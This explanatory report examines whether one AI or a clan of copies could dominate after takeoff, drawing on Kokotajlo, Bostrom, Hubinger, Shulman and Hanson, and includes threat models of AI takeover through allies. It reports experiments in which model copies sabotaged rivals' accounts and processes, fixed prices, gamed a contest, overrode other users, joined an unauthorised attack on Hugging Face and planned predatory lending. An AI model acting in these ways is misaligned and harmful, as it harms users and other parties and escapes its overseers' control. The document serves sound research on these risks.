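# Whether one AI or a group of its copies could get far enough ahead to dominate, and how likely that is

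## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. People who study takeoff ask when it might happen, how fast it would be, and who would hold power afterward. The outcome is unipolar if one party holds enough power that no rival can stop it, and multipolar if several parties with different aims keep enough power to check one another. The parties might be governments, companies or AI systems.

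CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes takeoff scenarios by their speed, continuity (smooth progress or sudden jumps), homogeneity (how alike the AI systems are) and polarity (how concentrated power is among different AI systems). Polarity comes in degrees. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* puts a single superintelligent system under one global authority at one extreme, and a diverse network of AI agents and human actors at the other.

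One estimate of the chance of a unipolar outcome comes from a forum comment, apparently by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who later founded the AI Futures Project. The comment is on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), a chat transcript published by Rob Bensinger and Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% but less than 90% likely that, in the "relevant period", either "one AI or copy-clan" would be "sufficiently ahead" of its rivals, or the leading AIs would share so much of their values and worldview that their cooperation was unlikely to break down badly. A copy-clan is a group of running copies of the same trained AI.

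He was answering a commenter named Brian, who doubted that a superhuman AI run by France, China or Facebook could take over the world unless it was exceedingly superhuman. Brian said that Russia, with its thousands of geniuses and large arsenal, probably could not do it either. Brian most doubted that a single unified entity would get extremely far ahead of everyone else, since developers could always run extra AIs with different values to watch the main ones.

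Kokotajlo replied with the example of the conquistadors, who fought among themselves during their conquests and still got about a hundred times their own number of native warriors to fight for them. By analogy, he imagined rival AIs in China and the United States, each persuading the local humans that the other side's AI was worse, until one AI or coalition won. So a world that starts out multipolar, with several competing powers, may not stay that way.

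### Two routes under one number

Kokotajlo's probability is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim stated as a number. It spans a wide range, from even odds to nine to one, and covers two different events joined by "or". In the first, a single AI or copy-clan has a sufficient lead. In the second, the leading AIs are so alike in outlook that they have little to fight about, whether or not any of them has a lead. His stated reasons for leaning unipolar were takeoff speed, which bears mainly on the first event, and homogeneity, which bears mainly on the second.

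The arithmetic of "or" matters here. The probability that at least one of the two events happens is

P(lead or likeness) = P(lead) + P(likeness without a lead).

Suppose someone thinks a sufficient lead has a 20% chance of happening, and that in half of the remaining cases the AIs would be alike enough to avoid serious conflict. The total is 20% + 40% = 60%, well within Kokotajlo's range, even though this person thinks a runaway leader is unlikely. Someone who puts 60% on the lead alone is also within the range. Because the published figure is consistent with both views, quoting it as the chance that one AI pulls far ahead overstates what he committed himself to.

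He was more confident of a weaker claim, that AIs would probably cooperate well enough that humans could not stay in control by playing them off against each other. This claim does not require a leading AI or near-identical values, only that the AIs get along better than their human overseers would like. Evidence that the leading developers are nearly level would therefore count against a large lead but not against the weaker claim.

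Brian answered that the overseers could forbid such cooperation. Someone plotting against a dictator has to fear that fellow plotters will inform on him, and AIs with different values might face the same risk. He had been reading about "coup-proofing", in which regimes set up several security agencies to watch one another. But he conceded that dictatorships tend to fall eventually, and that such measures alone were unlikely to keep humans in control for very long.

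### Models, copies and likeness

Developers train a modern AI system by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model does well on a vast supply of text and tasks. The trained model is in effect a large file. To use it, someone loads the file onto chips and gives it an input. Each running instance is a copy, and a developer with enough hardware can run thousands at once. They all have the same weights, but each has its own instructions, task and record of what has happened so far.

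This is why Kokotajlo mentions "one AI" and "copy-clan" together. A newly trained system could be put to work as many copies at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the field's vocabulary, noted that in the short term twice the funding buys about twice the computers, which can run twice as many copies of the software. He also raised the possibility of a "hardware overhang", in which the world already has enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed by the time someone writes human-level software.

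Brian expected several instances even in a fast takeoff inside a single laboratory. He thought that if training was very expensive, the developers might train only one model but would still deploy it more than once, and that clones of one model would have roughly the same values. Whether such clones would act as a single party is an empirical question, even if we call them a clan.

Different models can also be alike. *Homogeneity* quotes a definition by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who called a takeoff very homogeneous if it involves only one AI or many copies of the same one, and heterogeneous if it involves many AIs with very different training. He cared most about whether the deployed systems would all be equally aligned, or whether some would be aligned and others not. An AI is aligned if it pursues what the people responsible for it want.

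A commenter on Hubinger's post, *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, objected that people shouldn't call a takeoff homogeneous without saying in what respect. Systems might share their algorithms but differ in the data that developers use to adapt them to particular jobs. The objection seems right, and it applies to Kokotajlo's argument, which depends on AIs having similar values and worldviews. Similar designs support his argument only to the extent that they produce similar values.

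### Takeoff, intelligence explosion and the critical period

In Bostrom's account, takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has access to modern information sources and tools. The machine later matches the combined intellect of humanity, and takeoff is complete when it vastly exceeds that. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

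An intelligence explosion is one way for takeoff to go, with the AI's own work driving its improvement. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O ("optimization power") is the skilled effort going into improving it, and R ("recalcitrance") is how hard it is to improve. At first most of O comes from human engineers. At what he calls the crossover, the system starts to contribute more to O than everyone else combined, and from then on every gain in I also raises O.

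If R stays constant and the system does all the work on itself, the equation becomes dI/dt = I/k for some constant k. Its solution is I = A·e^(t/k), which is exponential growth. If R falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential. In Bostrom's illustration, a system's capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and 17.9 months after the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. He offers this as one of many possible trajectories, and physical limits would eventually end it. The equation doesn't specify how R behaves in reality, and much of the disagreement over takeoff speed is about R.

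Kokotajlo's claim depends on what he calls the "relevant period", which this report calls the critical period. It is the part of takeoff during which a large enough lead could decide who holds power. A large lead before this period may disappear before it matters, and a lead gained afterwards comes too late. Bostrom's crossover is a plausible starting point, but the period could start earlier if an AI helps one side get a decisive weapon before it can do most of its own research. It could also start later if an AI passes the crossover quickly but then has to wait years for factories.

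### What counts as unipolar

Brian and Kokotajlo soon found that they had been using "multipolar" differently. For Brian, a world was multipolar if it contained agents whose values differed to any nontrivial degree, even if they always managed to strike a bargain. He chose this low threshold on purpose. Humans are almost clones of one another, with the same basic algorithms and fairly similar upbringings, and their values still differ a lot. Small differences in training data, or just randomness in training, might also give AIs different values.

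Kokotajlo said people care about the distinction because they worry about conflict, so the test should be whether serious conflict is a significant possibility. He then agreed that, on Brian's definition, a multipolar takeoff was more likely than not.

He gave more than 50% to a unipolar takeoff in his own sense of the term, but less than 50% to one in Brian's sense. Some of his probability must therefore come from worlds where AIs with different values exist but their differences don't lead to serious conflict, either because one is too far ahead or because the differences are small enough to settle.

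Brian recognized that his definition was less firm than it looked. The United States is a single actor for many purposes and 330 million people for others. A crowd of AIs with somewhat different values might set up an overarching system of government, which could count as one pole. Even a single person has conflicting impulses. Brian observed that we tend to call a group "many" when we think its members might fight, which brought him back to Kokotajlo's test.

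Hubinger used "unipolar" in yet another way. When the critic asked what a heterogeneous unipolar takeoff could be, Hubinger answered that one human organisation might produce many different AI systems. In this usage the poles are organisations, and the AIs within one organisation can differ from each other to any degree.

The three usages give different verdicts on the same imagined worlds.

| Imagined world | Brian | Kokotajlo | Hubinger |
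|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's AI and its copies, with the same values, are far ahead of everyone | Unipolar | Unipolar | Unipolar |
| Three developers' AIs differ somewhat in values but reliably settle their disputes | Multipolar | Unipolar | Multipolar |
| One developer runs all the advanced AIs, and their values clash badly | Multipolar | Multipolar | Unipolar |

None of these usages quite matches the strict one, in which an outcome is unipolar if nobody can stop the strongest party. Three well-behaved AIs that could each block the others are multipolar in this sense, however friendly they are. The part of Kokotajlo's claim about AIs being alike leads to a strictly unipolar outcome only if the similar AIs also act as one party.

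### Singletons

Bostrom had already called the broadest version of the idea a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

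A singleton could be a world dictatorship, an unchallengeable AI or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also says that if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values and the people who held them would together make up an agency in his sense. A moral code could also be a singleton if it required its followers to favour one another and they could detect and punish cheats, since outsiders would then have a selfish reason to adopt it. A singleton "need not be monolithic", and may contain an enormous variety of agents who each pursue their own goals, as a liberal state does now. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

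A world could thus become a singleton by treaty or gradual convergence, without any AI ever taking the lead. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form a singleton, but his claim is about the long run and includes every way one could form. It lends little support to the idea that one AI will get ahead of the others during takeoff.

### Being ahead, being able to dominate, and dominating

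We can measure an AI's lead in time or in capability. A clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. A capability lead is how much more the leader can do than the follower at the same moment. A six-month clock-time lead may be a small capability lead when progress is slow and a very large one when progress is fast.

Bostrom calls the ability to dominate a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The "other advantages" matter because a party with the best AI may still lack chips, factories, soldiers or allies. Kokotajlo's phrase "sufficiently ahead" doesn't specify how far ahead is sufficient, or for what.

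The holder of such an advantage may choose not to use it to dominate. Bostrom's example is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union got the atomic bomb in 1949. The United States was ahead, but it is less clear whether it could have dominated the world. Bostrom says only that it may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one.

The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly rather than use it to rule the world. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike to keep the monopoly. The government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency, with no Security Council veto in nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he could see that the Soviet Union and its allies would be outvoted.

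Bostrom doubted that an AI in the same position would show the same restraint. States rarely risk everything for a chance at more, they observe moral limits, and they are often unsure what a grab for power would bring. An AI might want unlimited resources, consider no act forbidden, and predict the consequences better. These possibilities depend on what the AI wants, which a lead in capability does not determine. Forecasting domination requires estimating who will be ahead, how likely their lead is to be large enough to dominate, and how likely they are to use it to do so.

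## Whether copies of one AI act as a single party

Once a developer has trained the best model in the world, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Kokotajlo treats such a group as one contender for power, using the phrase "one AI or copy-clan". That is reasonable if the copies work toward the same ends. If they serve different people and hinder each other, the developer may still have a large lead, but the copies are not a single party.

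### Many workers from one training run

Copying matters because training is expensive and running is cheap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the weights) for every token, or word fragment, of training text. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for every token. With N parameters and D tokens of training text, the computing that went into training would therefore pay for

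6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

of work. Suppose D is 15 trillion, and a copy writes 50 tokens a second without a break, or about 1.6 billion a year. The training budget would then keep roughly 28,500 copies busy for a year. If training took three months, the same chips could run about 114,000 copies at once. The rule leaves out the cost of reading long inputs and of the later stages of training, so the real figure could be several times lower, but it would still be a large workforce.

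List prices support the same conclusion. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). A copy writing 50 tokens a second would cost $7.20 an hour, plus the charge for the tokens it reads.

### Emulations, superorganisms and clans

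The idea that copies might form a political unit is older than language models. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman applied it to emulations, software models of particular human brains that are accurate enough to do the work those people do. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

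Shulman thought such groups would outcompete ordinary, self-concerned emulations. An employer could save a worker's state at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterward. He guessed that this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks of under an hour, but the method works only if the copies don't mind being deleted. A group could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies and use the best student as the template for the next generation. If competition had already pushed wages down to the cost of renting hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let one lineage price the others out of the market.

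The same method could keep the group loyal. The group would test one saved version exhaustively, run any number of copies from it, and replace each copy before experience had time to change its values. Shulman imagined a government staffing its army, bureaucracy and police this way. He also imagined a war in which a first strike destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a disaster for self-concerned individuals, but a superorganism could treat the deaths as routine deletion and rebuild with the spoils. He concluded that emulations make a singleton easier to form than people might otherwise expect. In a seminar that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent programs in general.

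Today's models fit one part of this picture better than emulations do. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so every new session starts from the same saved state, and nobody has to persuade the old copy to step aside. An engineer at Anthropic ran a programming team this way, using a loop that started a new Claude session in a fresh container each time the last one finished. But the copies kept running notes on failed approaches and remaining tasks. Because later sessions could read these notes, the copies' behavior could still drift over time even though the weights stayed fixed.

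The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced by Shulman's argument and replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that both evolution and human organisations enforce shared values on small scales but mostly fail to on large ones. He argued that agents with identical values can still coordinate poorly, and that property rights, contracts and trade already deliver most of the gains that Shulman wanted from self-sacrifice. He also argued that constantly resetting every copy to one central version would slow innovation, because copies that had adapted to different jobs could not easily merge what they had learned. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than that job's specialist. Hanson thought emulations would at most support somewhat larger organisations than we have now.

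Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, still predicts that emulations will trust their "clan", the set of all copies of one original human, more than we trust our families or identical twins. He expects clans to borrow money, bear liability and bargain over wages as units, and to avoid having members argue or compete so that they stay united. He also expects other institutions to see clan nepotism as a serious problem and work hard to suppress it. He predicts many clans, with most wages going to the thousand most productive, and politics consisting largely of shifting coalitions among them. So even strong unity within a clan is not enough by itself for that clan to dominate.

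Hanson's point about specialists looks weaker for current AI than for emulations. Mediasat reports that Anthropic used Fable 5.2 to write an operating system, design circuit boards and solve two open problems in theoretical physics, so one set of weights can cover a wide range of work. Hanson's point that shared values don't guarantee coordination has held up better.

### Hubinger's argument and the replies to it

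Hubinger's 2020 post, *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, made a similar case about trained AI. Because training an AI costs much more than running it, he expected most organisations to buy or license the first advanced AI instead of training a competitor. Some would compete anyway, such as a state that didn't want to depend on another state's AI, but they would probably copy a method that had already worked because a failed training run is so expensive. The first AI would then help build its successors and pass on its alignment, good or bad. Less careful developers could eventually afford an equivalent of the first system, but by then the most advanced AIs would be well ahead of it.

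From this he concluded that AIs would find it very easy to coordinate, because they would be structurally similar and perhaps even have nearly identical weights. He also expected the AIs of the period to be either all aligned or all misaligned, to about the same degree, so humans with aligned AIs would never need to bargain with misaligned ones.

Licensing has spread copies of a few models widely. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba each train their own, so any similarity between the leading developers' models has to come from imitation, which links them less closely than shared weights would.

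The commenter who had asked in what respect a takeoff would be homogeneous thought Hubinger was overlooking fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a narrower task. Developers were already fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for many different tasks, and the commenter expected alignment to depend heavily on how they did it. Hubinger replied that a sufficiently general system only needs to be pointed at a task, through instructions or light fine-tuning, and that this doesn't change what the system is fundamentally trying to do. Asked whether this already applied to GPT-3, he said he had in mind systems that pursue their own goals fairly coherently, and that he felt pretty uncertain. Another commenter expected the learning algorithms to be similar but the trained models to differ, because fine-tuning can turn a model into more or less a different one.

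Some current products support Hubinger's view. Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. But this doesn't show what heavier fine-tuning would do, for instance by a military customer that wanted a loyal system.

The same critic objected that the argument about easy coordination would also apply to humans, who are structurally very similar and still fail to coordinate. Hubinger answered that AIs would be much more alike than people are. The critic later argued that people are more alike than AIs, because they share most of their design and upbringing, a point Brian also made. By contrast, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had a training environment nothing like GPT-3's. This argument is hard to extend to copies of a single model, because no two people have ever shared a complete set of memories and habits.

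The critic's third point does apply to exact copies. Identical systems can conflict if their preferences are indexical, meaning that what they refer to depends on who holds them. For example, two people who both think "I want to win" want incompatible things. Hubinger accepted that AIs would have such preferences, at least to the extent that they were aligned with users who have them. He expected copies to cooperate fairly effectively over these preferences. He thought bargaining between different groups of humans and their AIs could still fail, but that this risk was smaller than the risk from bargaining with misaligned AI.

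### Two copies with two users

Suppose Ana and Ben use copies of the same model and share 100 hours of computing time. Each asks for 80 hours. Training has given the model the goal "get my user as much of what they asked for as possible". Ana's copy therefore values an outcome by how many hours Ana gets, and Ben's copy by how many Ben gets. The copies have identical weights and the same written goal, but they cannot both get their users the 80 hours they asked for.

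Each copy can ask for half the time or flood the queue with requests. If both flood it, congestion wastes 40 hours. Each cell lists Ana's hours first, then Ben's.

| | B asks for half | B floods the queue |
|---|---|---|
| A asks for half | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| A floods the queue | 80, 20 | 30, 30 |

Ana gets more if A floods the queue, whether B holds back (80 instead of 50) or floods it too (30 instead of 20). The same is true for B's user, so both A and B flood the queue and each user ends up with 30, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

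Shared weights might solve this problem. If A is sure that B will reason exactly as it does, the only possible outcomes are the two in which they make the same choice, and the one worth 50 is better than the one worth 30. But this works only if A knows that B is a copy and their situations are nearly the same. If Ana's deadline is tonight and Ben's is next week, A can't assume that B will make the same choice.

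If the goal is instead "use the time for whichever work is most valuable", without the word "my", both copies rank the outcomes identically. They may still disagree about the facts, but their goals don't conflict. Shulman's superorganisms need a goal like this one.

Well-aligned copies of one AI may not act as a single party, because copies that faithfully serve different users take on those users' conflicts. Copies are most likely to be united if they all answer to one owner, in which case the owner is the party that matters, or if training has gone wrong and left them all with the same impersonal goal.

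Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments close to this example. In one, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, their similarity led them to settle on the same strategy, but they all defected at the same moment instead of cooperating, which lowered everyone's score.

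In another experiment, Anthropic put three instances of one model on a shared project. Each was told to convert the same program to a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

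Some Mythos 5 instances agreed to a performance contest between the languages, and the losers stopped following their own users' instructions. The instance working in Rust, however, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The truces support Hubinger's expectation that copies can cooperate despite indexical goals. But the copies had to negotiate these truces, often after one had already locked the others out, so they were less unified than the term "copy-clan" implies.

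Milder conflicts of interest also harm group performance. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated environments where people share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. The users were simulated, and Claude labelled some of the bad behaviour without a check against human judgment, but the main results came from mechanical scoring of the logs.

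Copies can also cooperate against outsiders while keeping separate goals. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. The agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they were given a private channel. They still matched prices to the penny without any direct channel, by watching a public board. This bears on Kokotajlo's weaker claim that AIs might get along better than their overseers would like. However, cooperation is easy in price-fixing because every seller gains from it. Dividing up power after seizing it would be more like the language contest.

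### Whether rival developers' models are alike

The second route to a unipolar outcome, in which the leading AIs are too alike to fight, depends on AIs from different developers being similar. Researchers have measured considerable similarity in these models' answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

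Open questions give a similar result. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that had many reasonable answers. In one example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver.

Copies of a single model can behave even more alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

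None of this shows that the models have the same goals. Two copies of a chess program choose the same move in any given position, but when they play each other, each still plays to win. Comparing models' answers can't detect this kind of opposition, because every model is given the same question in the same role. Correlated mistakes may come from similar training text, and shared metaphors from developers' similar ideas about what users like. Neither similarity shows which side a model would take if its developer's interests conflicted with a rival's.

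To learn about models' aims, researchers have to give the models conflicting interests and something to lose. *Worse Together* is a small step in that direction, and the problems that Paliskara and colleagues found varied considerably from model to model. Models that give similar answers can evidently still behave differently. The measurements of similarity are better evidence for a different danger, that many systems will make the same mistake at the same time.

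### What teams of copies can do

A developer that owns all the copies can give them one goal, which removes the problem of Ana and Ben. The copies must still be able to work together, and on some tasks they now do so very well. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder, and the model directed more than 1,000 copies that wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The system boots on a laptop and has a windowed interface and working drivers for disk, keyboard and network. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* also reports on the project.

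A similar team wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, while an earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. That is about nine times faster, but the team also used a newer model, so it's hard to say how much its size contributed. A long proof also suits this kind of team unusually well, because it divides into many small steps and a proof checker settles any dispute about whether a step is right.

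The work of finding security flaws in software can be split among copies almost as easily. Anthropic gave 45 copies of one model a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search. The copies built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while copies that worked separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were in parts of the code that the separate copies weren't told to search. In the parts they were told to search, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

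Results were much worse when the copies depended on each other's work. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. As teams of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 grew, a smaller share of their changes made it into the finished game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got its changes accepted. Assigning roles or making one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

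Copies with a common goal can also fail to pool what they know. In another test, Anthropic split the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four copies. The facts that all four held pointed to the wrong choice, and the facts that only one held pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single copy with all the facts was right nearly every time. According to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026), researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams of AI agents did worse than their most capable member, and that larger teams did worse than smaller ones. Even teams that were told which member was the expert fell short, because they tended to average the expert's view with everyone else's.

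These results support Hanson's remark that parties with matching values can still coordinate poorly. They also mean that counting copies overstates a developer's strength when the work can't be divided neatly among them. Newer models did better on several of these tests, so this limit may not last into the critical period.

Agents can also join a common project that nobody assigned them. The research groups METR and Redwood Research studied an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Infobae reports that once agents on the forum they shared had worked out how to carry out the attack, more than 90% of the 533 active agents took part. They knew that it was unethical and outside their task, but believed that helping the forum's research would be useful. A general readiness to help whoever is asking was enough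 to produce large-scale joint action, without a shared secret goal.

A team can also behave differently from its members. Anthropic and the research programme MATS compared teams with single agents on ten business-consulting tasks and two software tasks. In every task, the teams scored higher on the commercial goal and lower on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted ideas for raising its margins through new loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers because it recognised the plan as predatory lending, and it scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team designed a campaign aimed at low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

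The researchers attribute this to the division of labour. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, didn't consider the whole problem. When colleagues raised ethical concerns, these agents ignored their messages or left them out of later conversations. The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5 than with the older Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4. A copy-clan may therefore act as one party and still pursue something that no single copy would have chosen, so tests of one copy are a poor guide to what the clan would do with a lead.

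## How large a lead would be enough

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared how long takeoff lasts with how far apart rival projects usually are. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none may ever be far ahead. For takeoffs of intermediate length, he thought either outcome could easily happen.

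To estimate the usual gap, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military or symbolic reasons.

| Technology | Who had it first | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months |
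| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

If takeoff lasted a week, a leader with any of these gaps would finish before its rival began. Three of the six gaps would be long enough for that if takeoff lasted a year, and none would be if it lasted ten years. But six races between the same two countries are a small sample, and all of them required a lot of hardware. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer match for AI. British government cryptographers worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept them secret, and academics rediscovered them in 1976 and 1978. Bostrom had no good figures for large software projects, because companies release them in stages and rival products rarely do exactly the same things.

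Two projects can also be in takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year. An AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, where its own work starts to dominate its improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months early, so when it finishes, the follower is three months short of the crossover. If the leader had started only two months early, the follower would already be past the crossover and two months from finishing.

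In Bostrom's example, the leader becomes superintelligent six months before the follower. He concluded that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could disable its rivals. But whether the lead is enough depends on what the leader can build, break or take over in those six months.

### Thirty years at a faster pace

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used military history to try to work out how much a lead is worth. He started from a forecast by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People often cited Christiano as a reason to doubt that any one project would get a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo accepted the forecast for the sake of argument and said that one project still might.

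He borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score, which is the chance of winning if we ignore draws, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 400-point advantage therefore means about a 91% chance of winning, and 300 points about 85%. Kokotajlo applied the scale to countries at war. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, and that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined. He also thought that if all of 1939 Germany had appeared in 1910, it would have been about 400 points above the entire world of that year.

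His claim was that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. He pointed to warships, which new designs made obsolete every decade or so after 1850, and to fighter planes, which he thought could shoot down planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and progress becomes s times faster, the lead required is

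30 years / s

That is 3 years if progress is 10 times faster, and a little under four months if it is 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo miscalculated when he applied this. In his scenario the leading project's advantage shrinks to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At the speeds he had assumed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. It would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in the industrial era.

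The Elo figures are guesses, as he acknowledged, and comparing countries across time overstates the leader's advantage. The armies of 1910 had never seen a dive bomber, but a real rival 30 years behind would know that dive bombers existed and could try to buy some, capture some or prepare against them. One reader of the post similarly argued that each new battleship design gave its inventor only a brief advantage, because every country with suitable shipyards switched to it and the race started again.

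Another reader noticed that Kokotajlo's historical examples were countries, while his conclusion was about companies or projects. A country that is 30 years ahead has better mines, railways, factories and officers as well as better designs. A company sent 30 years into the past would have its knowledge and whatever it could persuade the people there to build. That could still be very valuable, but we can't judge how valuable from the historical cases.

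*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, estimates that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in. The coalition was roughly equal in numbers but 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two to three years, which is consistent with his estimate.

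The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can destroy an army in open desert, but the coalition didn't try to govern Iraq, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan were also far ahead of the people they fought, and both eventually withdrew. Kokotajlo answered that these were unconventional wars in which a rival superpower supplied the weaker side, so a lead measured in years doesn't describe them well. That is a fair defence of the examples he chose, but an AI trying to dominate the world could also face insurgents with powerful backers.

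### Conquest with local allies

Some conquerors have succeeded with much less than a 30-year lead. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo objected to the idea that a new AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru each overthrew an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, took key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Their guns took two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many of Cortés's men exchanged their steel armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

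Kokotajlo attributed their success largely to diplomacy. A conqueror can fight one rival at a time, and after each victory more people join the side that seems to be winning. He put native allies at 98% of Cortés's army. That is consistent with common estimates for the 1521 siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which give around 1,000 Spanish infantry and 50,000 to 200,000 allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs.

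Given these numbers, we could also describe the war as a local coalition overthrowing an empire with Spanish help. A commenter on the talk argued that the peoples of Mexico were never one side and were looking for allies against one another, particularly against whoever was strongest. After the war, the Spanish ruled through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Direct control came much later, and the last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933.

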